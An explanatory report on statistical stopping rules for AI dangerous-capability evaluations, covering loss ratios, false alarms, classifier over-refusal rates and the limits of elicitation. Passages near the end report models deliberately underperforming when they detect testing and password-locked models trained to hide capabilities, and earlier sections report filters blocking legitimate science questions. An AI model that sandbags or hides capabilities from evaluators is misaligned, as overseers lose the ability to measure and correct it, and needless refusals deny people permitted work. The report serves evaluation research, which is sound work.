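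P / (1 − P) ≤ 1 / L

The left-hand side is the odds that the model is dangerous. When L is 100, evaluators should declare the capability absent only if those odds are at most 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

To find out how much testing this requires, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the null result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds before testing by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. The null result is therefore strong enough if

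likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

If the evaluators begin with even odds and L is 100, the null result has to be at least 100 times less likely from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one. The table shows how many attempts, all without a harmful result, this requires. The first two results columns are Kaur's figures, and the third uses the same formula with a higher loss ratio.

| How often a dangerous model produces the harm | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
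|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 attempts | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 1 in 1,000 attempts | 4,602 | 9,204 | 13,806 |
| 1 in 10,000 attempts | 46,049 | 92,097 | 138,145 |

These figures assume that the attempts are roughly independent. Test prompts are often variations on a few templates, so a real evaluation would need more attempts. The figures also assume that an acceptable model still produces the harm half as often as a dangerous one. If an acceptable model never produced it, the evaluators would need 459 attempts instead of 915. Ruling out a capability completely raises harder problems that more attempts would not solve.

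The number of attempts needed depends much more on how rare the harm is than on L. Making a false absence ten times as bad adds 457 attempts in the first row, while making the harm ten times rarer adds more than 8,000 in the middle column. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough only for the first row.

Better elicitation can greatly reduce these numbers. Kaur considers an expert campaign that elicits the harm from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. Three independent campaigns that find nothing would satisfy the rule at L = 100. The percentages are illustrative, and each campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the last answer. Still, evaluators who have failed to elicit the harm with plain prompts would often learn more by improving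 their method than by running more of the same prompts.

### The costs implied by a trial's error rates

We can use the same reasoning in reverse to find the loss ratio that would make a trial's usual error rates the best choice. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* describes the common shortcut of comparing the two rates. In the running example, the trial has a 10% false negative rate and a 2.5% false positive rate, so the shortcut suggests that a false positive is four times as serious as a false negative.

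The shortcut is not quite right, because the relative weight designers give the two errors depends on how many of one kind they could trade for the other. Lowering the final threshold slightly, from 1.96 to 1.95, would let through about 6 more of every 10,000 useless drugs and about 18 more of every 10,000 good ones. Suppose half of all drugs work exactly as hoped and the rest do nothing. Designers who keep the threshold at 1.96 are then turning down a trade of one more false positive for about three fewer false negatives. They are acting as if a false positive is about three times as bad as a false negative, which corresponds to an L of about one third.

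Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, gives a formula for the threshold that minimises the total cost of errors. With even prior odds, and written in terms of L, it is

z = θ/2 − ln(L)/θ

θ is the average final z-value when the effect is real (3.24 in the running example), and ln is the natural logarithm. If an evaluation produced evidence as strong as this trial's, the best thresholds would be as follows.

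| Loss ratio (L) | Declare the capability present if z is above | False absences | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (the trial's usual rates) | 1.96 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1.62 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.12% | 42% |
| 1,000 | −0.51 | 0.01% | 70% |

At L = 100, evaluators should declare the capability present on very weak evidence. In the drug trial, a z of 0.20 would mean the drug was ahead of placebo by only 0.6 points, when the company had hoped for 10.

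A false alarm rate of 42% is very high, but the usual threshold does much worse if each false alarm counts as 1 and each false absence as 100. Among 200 models, half of them dangerous, the usual threshold misses ten dangerous models and raises two or three false alarms, for a total of about 1,000. The threshold for L = 100 misses about one dangerous model in 850 and restricts 42 of the 100 harmless ones, for a total of about 54.

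Developers would have good reason to object to those 42 restrictions, which also have costs. Evaluators can avoid most of the restrictions by collecting more evidence. Keeping false absences at 0.12% while returning false alarms to 2.5% takes about 2.4 times as much data. With that much data, they could reduce the total cost further by accepting a few more false alarms. For a 2.5% false alarm rate to minimize the total cost at L = 100, they would need about three times the original data, and false absences would fall to about 0.015%.

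An evaluator with a high loss ratio and a disappointing run of results therefore has to either collect more data or restrict the model on weak evidence.

### Whether to run one more round

Evaluators also have to decide whether another round of elicitation is worth running. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if its recipient made the best use of it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) shows that learning more does not reduce expected loss if the final action is already fixed, so information helps only when it might change the decision.

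For an evaluation, call the chance that the next round finds the capability q₁ if the model has it, and q₀ if the model lacks it. Before the round, the evaluators would choose the cheaper verdict, with an expected loss of min(LP, 1 − P). Afterwards they can choose again, in light of the result. The value of the round is the difference:

Value = min(LP, 1 − P) − [ min(LPq₁, (1 − P)q₀) + min(LP(1 − q₁), (1 − P)(1 − q₀)) ]

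The first term in the square brackets covers a round that finds the capability, and the second covers a null result. The evaluators should run the round if its value is greater than its cost.

In an illustrative case, a false alarm costs a developer £1 million and a false absence costs society £100 million. After three weeks of null results, the evaluators think there is a 5% chance that the model can break into the simulated network. Clearing the model would have an expected cost of £5 million and restricting it £950,000, so they should restrict it for now.

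Suppose fine-tuning reveals the capability 90% of the time when the model has it and never raises a false alarm. A null result would then reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.5%, low enough to clear it. The expected cost falls from £950,000 to £500,000, so the fine-tuning round is worth running if it costs less than £450,000.

A weaker method might be worth nothing. If fine-tuning would reveal the capability only 60% of the time, a null result would leave a 2% chance of danger, and the evaluators would restrict the model whatever they found. But if the failures of two such rounds were independent, two null results would lower the chance to about 0.8%, and the pair would be worth £150,000. For this reason, *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* includes a two-step-ahead version of the calculation.

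Now suppose the evaluators are more confident at the start and put the chance of danger at 0.5%. Kaur's rule already allows them to declare absence. The 60% method has only a 0.3% chance of finding anything, and a futility rule that stops below a 20% chance of success would have ended the work long before. But a 0.3% chance of preventing a £100 million loss is worth £300,000. If the round costs less than that, the evaluators should run it even though they expect it to find nothing.

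The hardest number to obtain is q₁. Kaur recommends estimating it by running the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and counting how often the procedure finds the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report this rate.

### What the argument depends on

Nobody knows L precisely. It depends on how much harm the model could do, how easily the developer could correct a mistake, and whose losses count. In discussing which AI companies should face audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that different groups may tolerate one kind of error more readily than the other. A developer that counted only its own losses could estimate a much lower L than a government would. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, cites a suggestion that people other than the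 researchers may be better placed to judge the losses from errors.

L can also be low for good reasons. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, missing the capability in a new one adds little danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this added danger "marginal risk" and warns that small increases can add up to a large one over time.

The prior probability that the model is dangerous matters as much as L. With L at 100 and a prior of 1%, Grieve's formula, adjusted for the prior, gives a rate of about 5% for each error, so the false alarm rate is no longer 42%. Under Kaur's rule, evaluators with the same prior could clear the model in the table's first row after two failed attempts, and with a slightly lower prior they could clear it without any test.

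A prior that low might be reasonable for a small model that closely resembles others already tested, but it would be hard to defend for the strongest models in areas where AI is already dangerous. The *Singapore Consensus* points to evidence that leading models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, and that some are increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. It adds that some developers have been unable to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models.

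The prior also changes what a drug trial's error rates imply. The three-to-one ratio assumed that half of all drugs work. If only one in ten works, the same error rates instead imply that missing a good drug is three times as bad as passing a useless one. The rates alone therefore cannot prove that drug developers consider false positives worse. What happens after each mistake is better evidence for a reversal.

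Finally, the argument holds only if the verdict changes what the developer does. If the developer would release the model without safeguards whatever the evaluators found, longer testing would not prevent any harm. If it would apply the safeguards anyway, a false verdict of absence would do little damage, and the evaluators could stop early.

Many developers could choose something in between, such as limiting access or guarding the weights more closely while testing continues. Aisbett proposes testing a hypothesis at several thresholds at once, with a different action attached to each. The results suggest that this may lead to smaller losses on average than a single "optimal" threshold based on wrong assumptions about losses or priors. If an evaluator is unsure whether L is 10 or 1,000, a weak null result could justify releasing the model to a small group of monitored users, but publishing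 the weights would require a much stronger one.

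## The case that false alarms are costly too

If evaluators treated a false absence as infinitely bad, they would have to declare every model dangerous. They would reach the same verdict on a model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon as on one that can give expert help, so the developer could skip the testing and simply apply the safeguards.

Alarms lose most of their value as evidence well before L becomes infinite. In the running example of a drug trial, a pass multiplies the odds that the drug works by 36 (90% divided by 2.5%). At the threshold for L = 100, the false alarm rate is 42%, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by only 2.4. If one model in ten were dangerous and evaluators kept that threshold, about four in five alarms would be false.

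Evaluators might accept more false alarms in exchange for far more trustworthy null results. The right choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and developers have published figures for only part of that harm.

### Blocked work

A developer that suspects a model could help someone build a biological weapon usually releases it behind a filter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange and block anything resembling weapons work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first generation refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation, which made it hard to deploy. The new version runs a light check on every exchange and a more intensive one only on those that look suspicious. When it ran alongside the live system without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05% of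 traffic. That is 500 exchanges per million instead of 3,800, and some of the 500 may be real attempts at misuse.

These averages don't show who gets blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested the first generation of classifiers on harmless chemistry questions. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of those from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, which is much harder. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so the rate may since have fallen. Even so, false alarms probably affect working scientists most, and there seems to be no public figure for how often current filters block them.

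OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports error rates for the filter on ChatGPT agent, a 2025 model that can browse the web and run code. In a test on deliberately difficult biology exchanges, the filter caught 84% of the dangerous ones, and 65% of the exchanges it flagged were dangerous. For every 1,000 dangerous exchanges in such a test, it would miss about 160 and wrongly block about 450 safe ones. OpenAI chose this balance and acknowledges that the filter will sometimes block safe uses. The rate of wrongly blocked exchanges should be much lower in ordinary use, because ordinary users rarely ask such borderline questions.

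Low false alarm rates are also hard to prove. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a screen for gene-editing plans that refused none of 288 legitimate ones, all of which came from three templates. If each plan counts as an independent test, the true refusal rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. If each template counts as one test, that limit rises to 63%. Kaur's warning about near-identical test prompts applies here too.

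Some mistaken restrictions make people less safe. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples from computer security. After the July 2026 attack on its systems, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. In a US government competition, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and wrote patches for 11. A false alarm that kept such tools from defenders could lead to the kind of harm evaluators are trying to prevent.

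### Delay, staff time and credibility

Other losses are harder to measure. A false alarm may delay or stop a release, and customers then go without the model too. There appears to be no public estimate of the losses from such a delay. Developers can reduce them by building safeguards early. Anthropic began preparing stronger protections after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before it knew whether the next model would need them.

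False alarms also take up evaluators' time. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break their new filter, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Much of that work will be useful for later models, even if the current one turns out to be harmless. But other hazards get less attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies and found that most had almost no commitment to looking for previously unknown risks. Evaluators who spend another month on an ambiguous biology result can't spend that month looking for those risks. Nobody seems to have published how evaluators divide their hours between hazards, so there is no figure for this lost time either.

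Repeated warnings that nobody can confirm may also become less persuasive. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but that it often could not tell whether they had passed them. It applied the safeguards anyway, and found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for joint action across the industry. This is one company's impression, and it concerns unresolved alarms rather than ones known to be false. A survey of whether officials took each successive warning less seriously would be better evidence.

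### What developers did when they could not rule a capability out

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the best-known case. The company's threshold is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, produce or deploy weapons of mass destruction. In tests before its May 2025 release, Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some related tasks, including acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

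None of this showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule it out and released the model under AI Safety Level 3, its stricter set of protections. These included the classifiers and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights. Anthropic expected the classifiers to require moderately more computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, so it offered exemptions to vetted organisations. It continued testing Opus 4 and said it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary.

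OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the model ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. But ChatGPT agent scored below experts at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, and biologists who tried it thought its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

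OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It classed the model as High capability anyway, reasoning that its previous models had been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together cross it. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, recommended the approach to other developers in *Risky Business*.

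The safeguards also hindered legitimate researchers. OpenAI trained the model never to give detailed practical help on dual-use biology, work that could serve either medicine or weapons, such as some vaccine research. It was building a programme to give vetted users a less restricted version. OpenAI later took the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking, again without definitive evidence.

It is still unclear whether the 2025 alarms were false. CSIS cites a study in which people using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people using only the internet. But a trial of mid-2025 models with 153 participants found no significant effect on whether participants could complete the laboratory work. That trial could have missed a real effect, and producing a virus takes much more than writing a protocol.

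The alarms may also have been early rather than wrong. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, that model probably crossed the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. If so, Anthropic would have needed the safeguards within about a year anyway, and an unnecessary alarm over Opus 4 would mainly have meant adopting them sooner. This is a reason to tolerate more false alarms when capabilities are rising quickly.

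### The loss ratios behind these decisions

Outsiders can use a developer's choices to estimate the L it acts on. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ordinary protections and Opus 4 under stricter ones. Suppose it thought Sonnet had a 2% chance of being over the threshold and Opus a 20% chance. Both decisions would then make sense under Kaur's rule for any L between 4 and 49. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the safeguards would have cost the same both times. If Anthropic published its real estimates, outsiders could calculate the range for its L.

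Published policies do not give an explicit ratio. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to describe significant actions such as pausing development. A company with such a policy could act as though L were 5 for one model and 500 for the next.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used for the Opus 4 decision was relatively clear about inconclusive results. A model could have ordinary protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the tests left that uncertain, the model needed stronger protections, and Anthropic also had to check that it did not need even stronger ones.

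Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The newer policy pairs capability thresholds with safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. According to the outside summary of the Mythos Preview evaluation, the emphasis has shifted from ruling capabilities in or out towards overall judgements of risk. By May 2026, when Anthropic revised one of the thresholds again, the policy had reached version 3.3.

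This flexibility could prevent some needless restrictions, but also makes it harder to check whether a company has set L too low. One example is Anthropic's verdict that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the tests could no longer measure its limits, and the verdict rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Yet Anthropic had strengthened safeguards for Opus 4 because biology tests were inconclusive. It may have thought automated research less likely, but without its probabilities and costs we cannot tell whether it also used a lower L.

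In 2026 Anthropic also compared new models with ones it had already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not exceed the company's most capable one, and the card for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Such comparisons could reduce testing time and false alarms, but if evaluators missed a capability in the stronger model, they could miss it in the new one too.

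In March 2026, OpenAI extended its precautions to cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in that area. Mistaken restrictions could keep these tools from defenders who need them.

### False alarms in health and environmental regulation

Other fields have a longer record of precautions that may have been unnecessary. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified, and the researchers concluded that fear of false alarms was no reason to avoid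 precaution.

The four false alarms were:

- a mass vaccination programme against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener
- US regulators' reluctance to approve irradiated food
- extra planting of maize in 1971, ahead of a crop disease that proved much milder than expected

The count is low partly because of how false alarms are defined. In the full list in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, 28 cases were real risks, 32 were still unresolved, and 24 were not counted as false alarms for other reasons, such as regulators never having acted. Without those 24, false alarms make up 4 of 64 cases, or 6%. If every unresolved risk turned out not to exist, they would make up 36 of 64, or 56%. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that some of the "real" risks had never been shown to cause harm, which would raise the upper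 figure further.

We also can't use the study to estimate how often precaution in general proves unnecessary, because its cases came from critics' complaints and not from a sample of all precautionary decisions. AI developers might raise false alarms more often than regulators do, because a developer can switch on a filter quickly. Hansen and Tickner suggest that slow procedures and legal challenges keep regulators from acting on weak evidence.

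In 1976 an unfamiliar flu infected soldiers at a US army base, and experts feared a pandemic like the one in 1918. The government set out to vaccinate all 200 million Americans and reached 40 million, but the pandemic never came. By December the government had received 107 reports of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The vaccinations and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $224 million.

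By comparison, the 1957 flu pandemic cost the US $7 billion and killed about 70,000 Americans, and the 1968 pandemic cost $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, L was between about 17 and 31, counting only money. Hansen and Tickner think that, even with hindsight, the government was not obviously wrong to act.

One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. That would have avoided the injuries, although other officials feared that the vaccine would then reach people too late. A developer faces a similar choice when it can prepare safeguards and wait for stronger evidence before switching them on.

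Food irradiation shows what can happen when nobody revisits a precaution. US regulators withdrew approval for irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals, and approved no new uses for about 15 years. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. According to Hansen and Tickner, the mistake did little harm because better hygiene could achieve the same result. Similarly, blocking an AI model does less harm if its users have a good substitute. Hansen and Tickner recommend planning from the start to re-examine each decision, as Anthropic said it would with Opus 4.

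### The cost depends on the precaution

The argument over false alarms is largely about what developers do when an alarm sounds, because both costs in L depend on that response. The illustrative figures below are for a model that could cause £100 million of harm if it is dangerous and the developer does nothing.

| Precaution | Cost if the model is harmless | Net harm prevented if it is dangerous | L | Worth taking if the chance of danger is above |
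|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on one narrow topic | £0.1 million | £80 million | 800 | 0.12% |
| Release to vetted users only | £5 million | £95 million | 19 | 5% |
| No release | £50 million | £100 million | 2 | 33% |

Evaluators who see a 2% chance that the model is dangerous should recommend only the filter. Once the filter is in place, cancelling the release prevents only another £20 million of harm, so L for that decision falls to about 0.4. The developer should then cancel only if the chance of danger is above about 71%.

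Better filters therefore justify more false alarms. If blocked exchanges were the only harm from a false alarm, their fall from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic would have raised L nearly eightfold. But a filter does little once the weights are public, so the main precaution for a developer that planned to publish a model is to keep the weights private, and a false alarm then does more harm.

Developers could measure much of the harm from a false alarm with records they already have. Experts could review a random sample of about 400 blocked exchanges, enough to estimate the share blocked by mistake to within 5 percentage points. Developers could then survey the people affected to learn whether they found another way to do the work or gave up. They could also publish how long each alarm delayed a release and how many hours evaluators spent on it.

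The harm prevented is much harder to estimate because there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to draw on. Estimates would have to combine expert judgement, trials that measure how much a model helps people complete dangerous work, and tests of how much of that help the safeguards remove. Developers could also retest models they had restricted as a precaution and publish the results, which would show how many of the alarms were false.

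## The case that no stopping rule can establish absence

The dispute over the costs of error is about how much testing evaluators need, and it assumes that more testing makes a verdict more reliable. Some researchers think that no amount of testing can show that a model lacks a capability. If they are right, crossing even the most cautious stopping boundary would not justify concluding that the capability is absent.

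Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a test network can do at least that much. If the model fails, a better method might still succeed, and nobody has a principled way to tell whether the methods tried so far were the best ones.

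### Why a search differs from a trial

A drug trial's false negative rate holds because the company tests the same treatment on similar patients throughout. Evaluators who keep changing methods are searching for one that works, so a futility boundary cannot guarantee an error rate. Sequential tests don't solve this, because they correct for repeated looks at the data but still assume that the process stays the same between looks.

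Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them within several attempts. More runs with the original setup would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

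Software testers have long faced a similar question when using fuzzers, programs that run other software on many generated inputs to find bugs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what assurance a fuzzing campaign gives if it finds no bugs, and when it is safe to stop. *STADS* (2018) answers by adapting methods from ecology, treating each new program behaviour as a new species. Testers estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour, and use that estimate as a guide to the remaining risk.

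That estimate assumes that the chance of each discovery stays roughly constant. Fuzzers adapt to what they find, which distorts the estimate badly at the start of a campaign and less as discoveries slow down. In an elicitation campaign, evaluators often switch methods because progress is slow, so they would be changing the process just as the estimate was becoming trustworthy.

### How much evidence a run of failures provides

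Suppose evaluators accept this problem and stick to one method. A null result may still be weak evidence. Kaur, whose loss-ratio rule sets how strong a null result has to be, also shows how quickly its value falls as the harm becomes rarer. If a dangerous model produces the harm once in 1,000 attempts and an acceptable one half as often, the likelihood ratio after 520 failures is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

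Evaluators who initially put the chance that the model was dangerous at 50% would lower their estimate to about 44%. If a dangerous model produced the harm once in 100 attempts, the same 520 failures would lower the estimate to 7%. If it produced the harm once in 10,000 attempts, the estimate would still be 49%.

Kaur also calculates the chance of a false certification, in which a model that does produce the harm shows none of it during the test:

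| How often the model produces the harm | 250 attempts | 520 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that produces the harm once in 1,000 attempts on average would, more often than not, get through all 520 without producing it. After zero successes in 520 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 0.57%. At that limit, an attacker would succeed nearly six times in every 1,000 attempts.

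Evaluators can also work out the rarest harm they could ever certify as acceptable. Write N for the largest number of independent attempts they can afford, r for the acceptable model's harm rate as a fraction of the dangerous model's, and τ for the likelihood ratio they need. The limit is then approximately

lowest rate = ln(1/τ) / (N × (1 − r))

With 100,000 attempts and r at one half, evaluators can halve the odds of danger only if the harm occurs at least once in about 72,000 attempts. They can cut the odds a hundredfold only if it occurs at least once in about 10,900. Rarer harms would require a larger benchmark than the budget allows. Kaur does not claim that biological or chemical weapons fall below the limit, because the true rates are contested and mostly unmeasured.

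Kaur's conclusion is more moderate than Barnett and Thiergart's. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence of safety than a single harmful output would be of danger, so evaluators can reasonably stop testing for harms that common. But Kaur agrees with the sceptics about complete absence, because a clean benchmark of any size barely changes the odds that some method could draw out a rare capability.

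### Methods for measuring rare events

Newer statistical methods can lower Kaur's limit for some harms. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a model by adjusting its internal activations. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. If the same reduction applied to the 92,097 attempts that Kaur's rule requires at that rate when L is 100, evaluators would need about 4,600 to 9,200.

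In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from the queries they tested to a larger number. They estimate how likely each test query is to trigger a behaviour and study how the highest of those probabilities grows as they add queries. Their forecasts held for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

These methods require someone to name the harm in advance, and their results depend on the prompts. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. Their work also mostly concerns whether a model will answer a harmful request, not whether it can carry out a difficult attack.

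Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming is good at finding prompts that make a model fail but cannot measure how common failures are, because it searches instead of sampling. They estimate the probability of failure by defining a distribution of prompts and then working through increasingly severe behaviours in stages. The probability of reaching the last stage is the product of the probabilities at each stage, and those are large enough to measure with as few as 200 queries.

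In tests on models that ramble or repeat themselves, the method's results varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. The paper warns against reading the estimated probabilities as rates in real use. Introducing a new scaffold changes the distribution again, so earlier estimates may no longer apply.

### What counts as one attempt

All of these sample sizes count independent attempts, and prompts written from the same template are not independent. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by

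1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between responses within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a clean result more likely from a dangerous model.

Evaluators can also confuse counts of prompts with counts of responses. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response from Claude 2 that was more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so a release decision should depend on that missing figure.

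Sampling more answers per request can reveal many more harmful responses. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, and responded harmfully at least once to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times.

Expert campaigns reduce the number of trials even further, because Kaur counts each campaign as a single trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

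By this standard, three weeks of failure on the simulated network count as a single trial. At 95% confidence, one failed trial is consistent with a method that works up to 95% of the time. Three independent failures lower that limit to 63%. Bringing it below 10% takes 29 failures, each by a fresh team, and few evaluators could afford to hire that many teams.

### Why a null result needs a positive control

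Evaluators can do much better if they have measured how often their method works on positive controls. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into the network, and a campaign fails. If the same procedure never raises a false alarm and finds the capability in 90% of positive controls, the chance falls to about 2.4%. If it finds the capability in only 20% of controls, the chance falls only to about 17%. Without the controls, evaluators can't tell how much a failed campaign should lower their estimate.

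A high detection rate does not make a null result strong evidence of absence if the procedure also flags most acceptable models. Kaur compares the expert campaign described earlier, which flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, with a procedure that flags 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. One null result from the campaign reduces the odds of danger ninefold, while five null results from the other procedure reduce them less than eightfold.

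In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide a capability until someone enters a password, to serve as controls. Researchers know the capability is there, so they can measure which elicitation techniques recover it without the password. The work responds to cases where people drew hidden capabilities out of real models, sometimes long after release.

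Controls also have weaknesses. If evaluators find the capability in all ten of ten controls, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. A deliberately hidden capability may also be easier to recover than a naturally obscure one. And a control can only test for abilities that researchers have already seen in some model, so evaluators may have no suitable control for a capability that would be new to the field.

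### Limits on attackers and limits on the model

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* helps evaluators decide which claims of absence they can establish by distinguishing two tasks that use similar tools. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could get a model to do by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation does the same for what the model itself might do in deployment situations that the tests did not contain.

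When the threat is human attackers, evaluators can use a stand-in at least as dangerous as they are. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the likely lone terrorists combined. If the red team fails with a model, the terrorists would probably fail too. The red team only has to be better than the attackers, which evaluators can judge by comparing the two groups' labour and skills, so they don't have to find the model's true limit.

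The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, because Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle, but they think current evaluations very probably fail the test. Amateurs may be easy to outperform, but a government with large resources and secret expertise may not be, and outsiders can't easily find out how good it is.

The limit on the model's own behaviour is harder to establish. An ordinary evaluation works only if the model performs as well as it can, an assumption that *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes explicit. A model might underperform because it can tell it is being tested, or for other reasons. Kaur notes that a detection rate measured on a positive control would then be too high.

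Fine-tuning on the task can remove much of this underperformance, but only if the trainers can recognise a better performance. Redwood expects that to become difficult where models surpass people, or where a model's best strategy looks nothing like a human's. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques for steering models on tasks that humans cannot supervise, and none did reliably well on all three of the study's realistic challenges. Evaluators therefore have better grounds for claiming that a particular group of people cannot misuse a model than for claiming that the model could never behave dangerously.

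### When evaluators report the worst danger they found

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this one-sided evidence can mislead evaluators. The paper places an AI system's true danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assumes that evaluators report the most severe danger they detect. It also assumes no false alarms, so the reported danger can be too low but never too high.

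Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which measures how thoroughly the evaluators test for that level of danger. If the rate is k everywhere above the threshold, the chance of missing a crossing is

exp(−k × distance above the threshold)

Suppose the threshold is 5, the model has reached 10 and k is 0.5. The chance that the tests never reveal the crossing is then exp(−2.5), or about 8%. The report also understates the danger by about 2 points on average.

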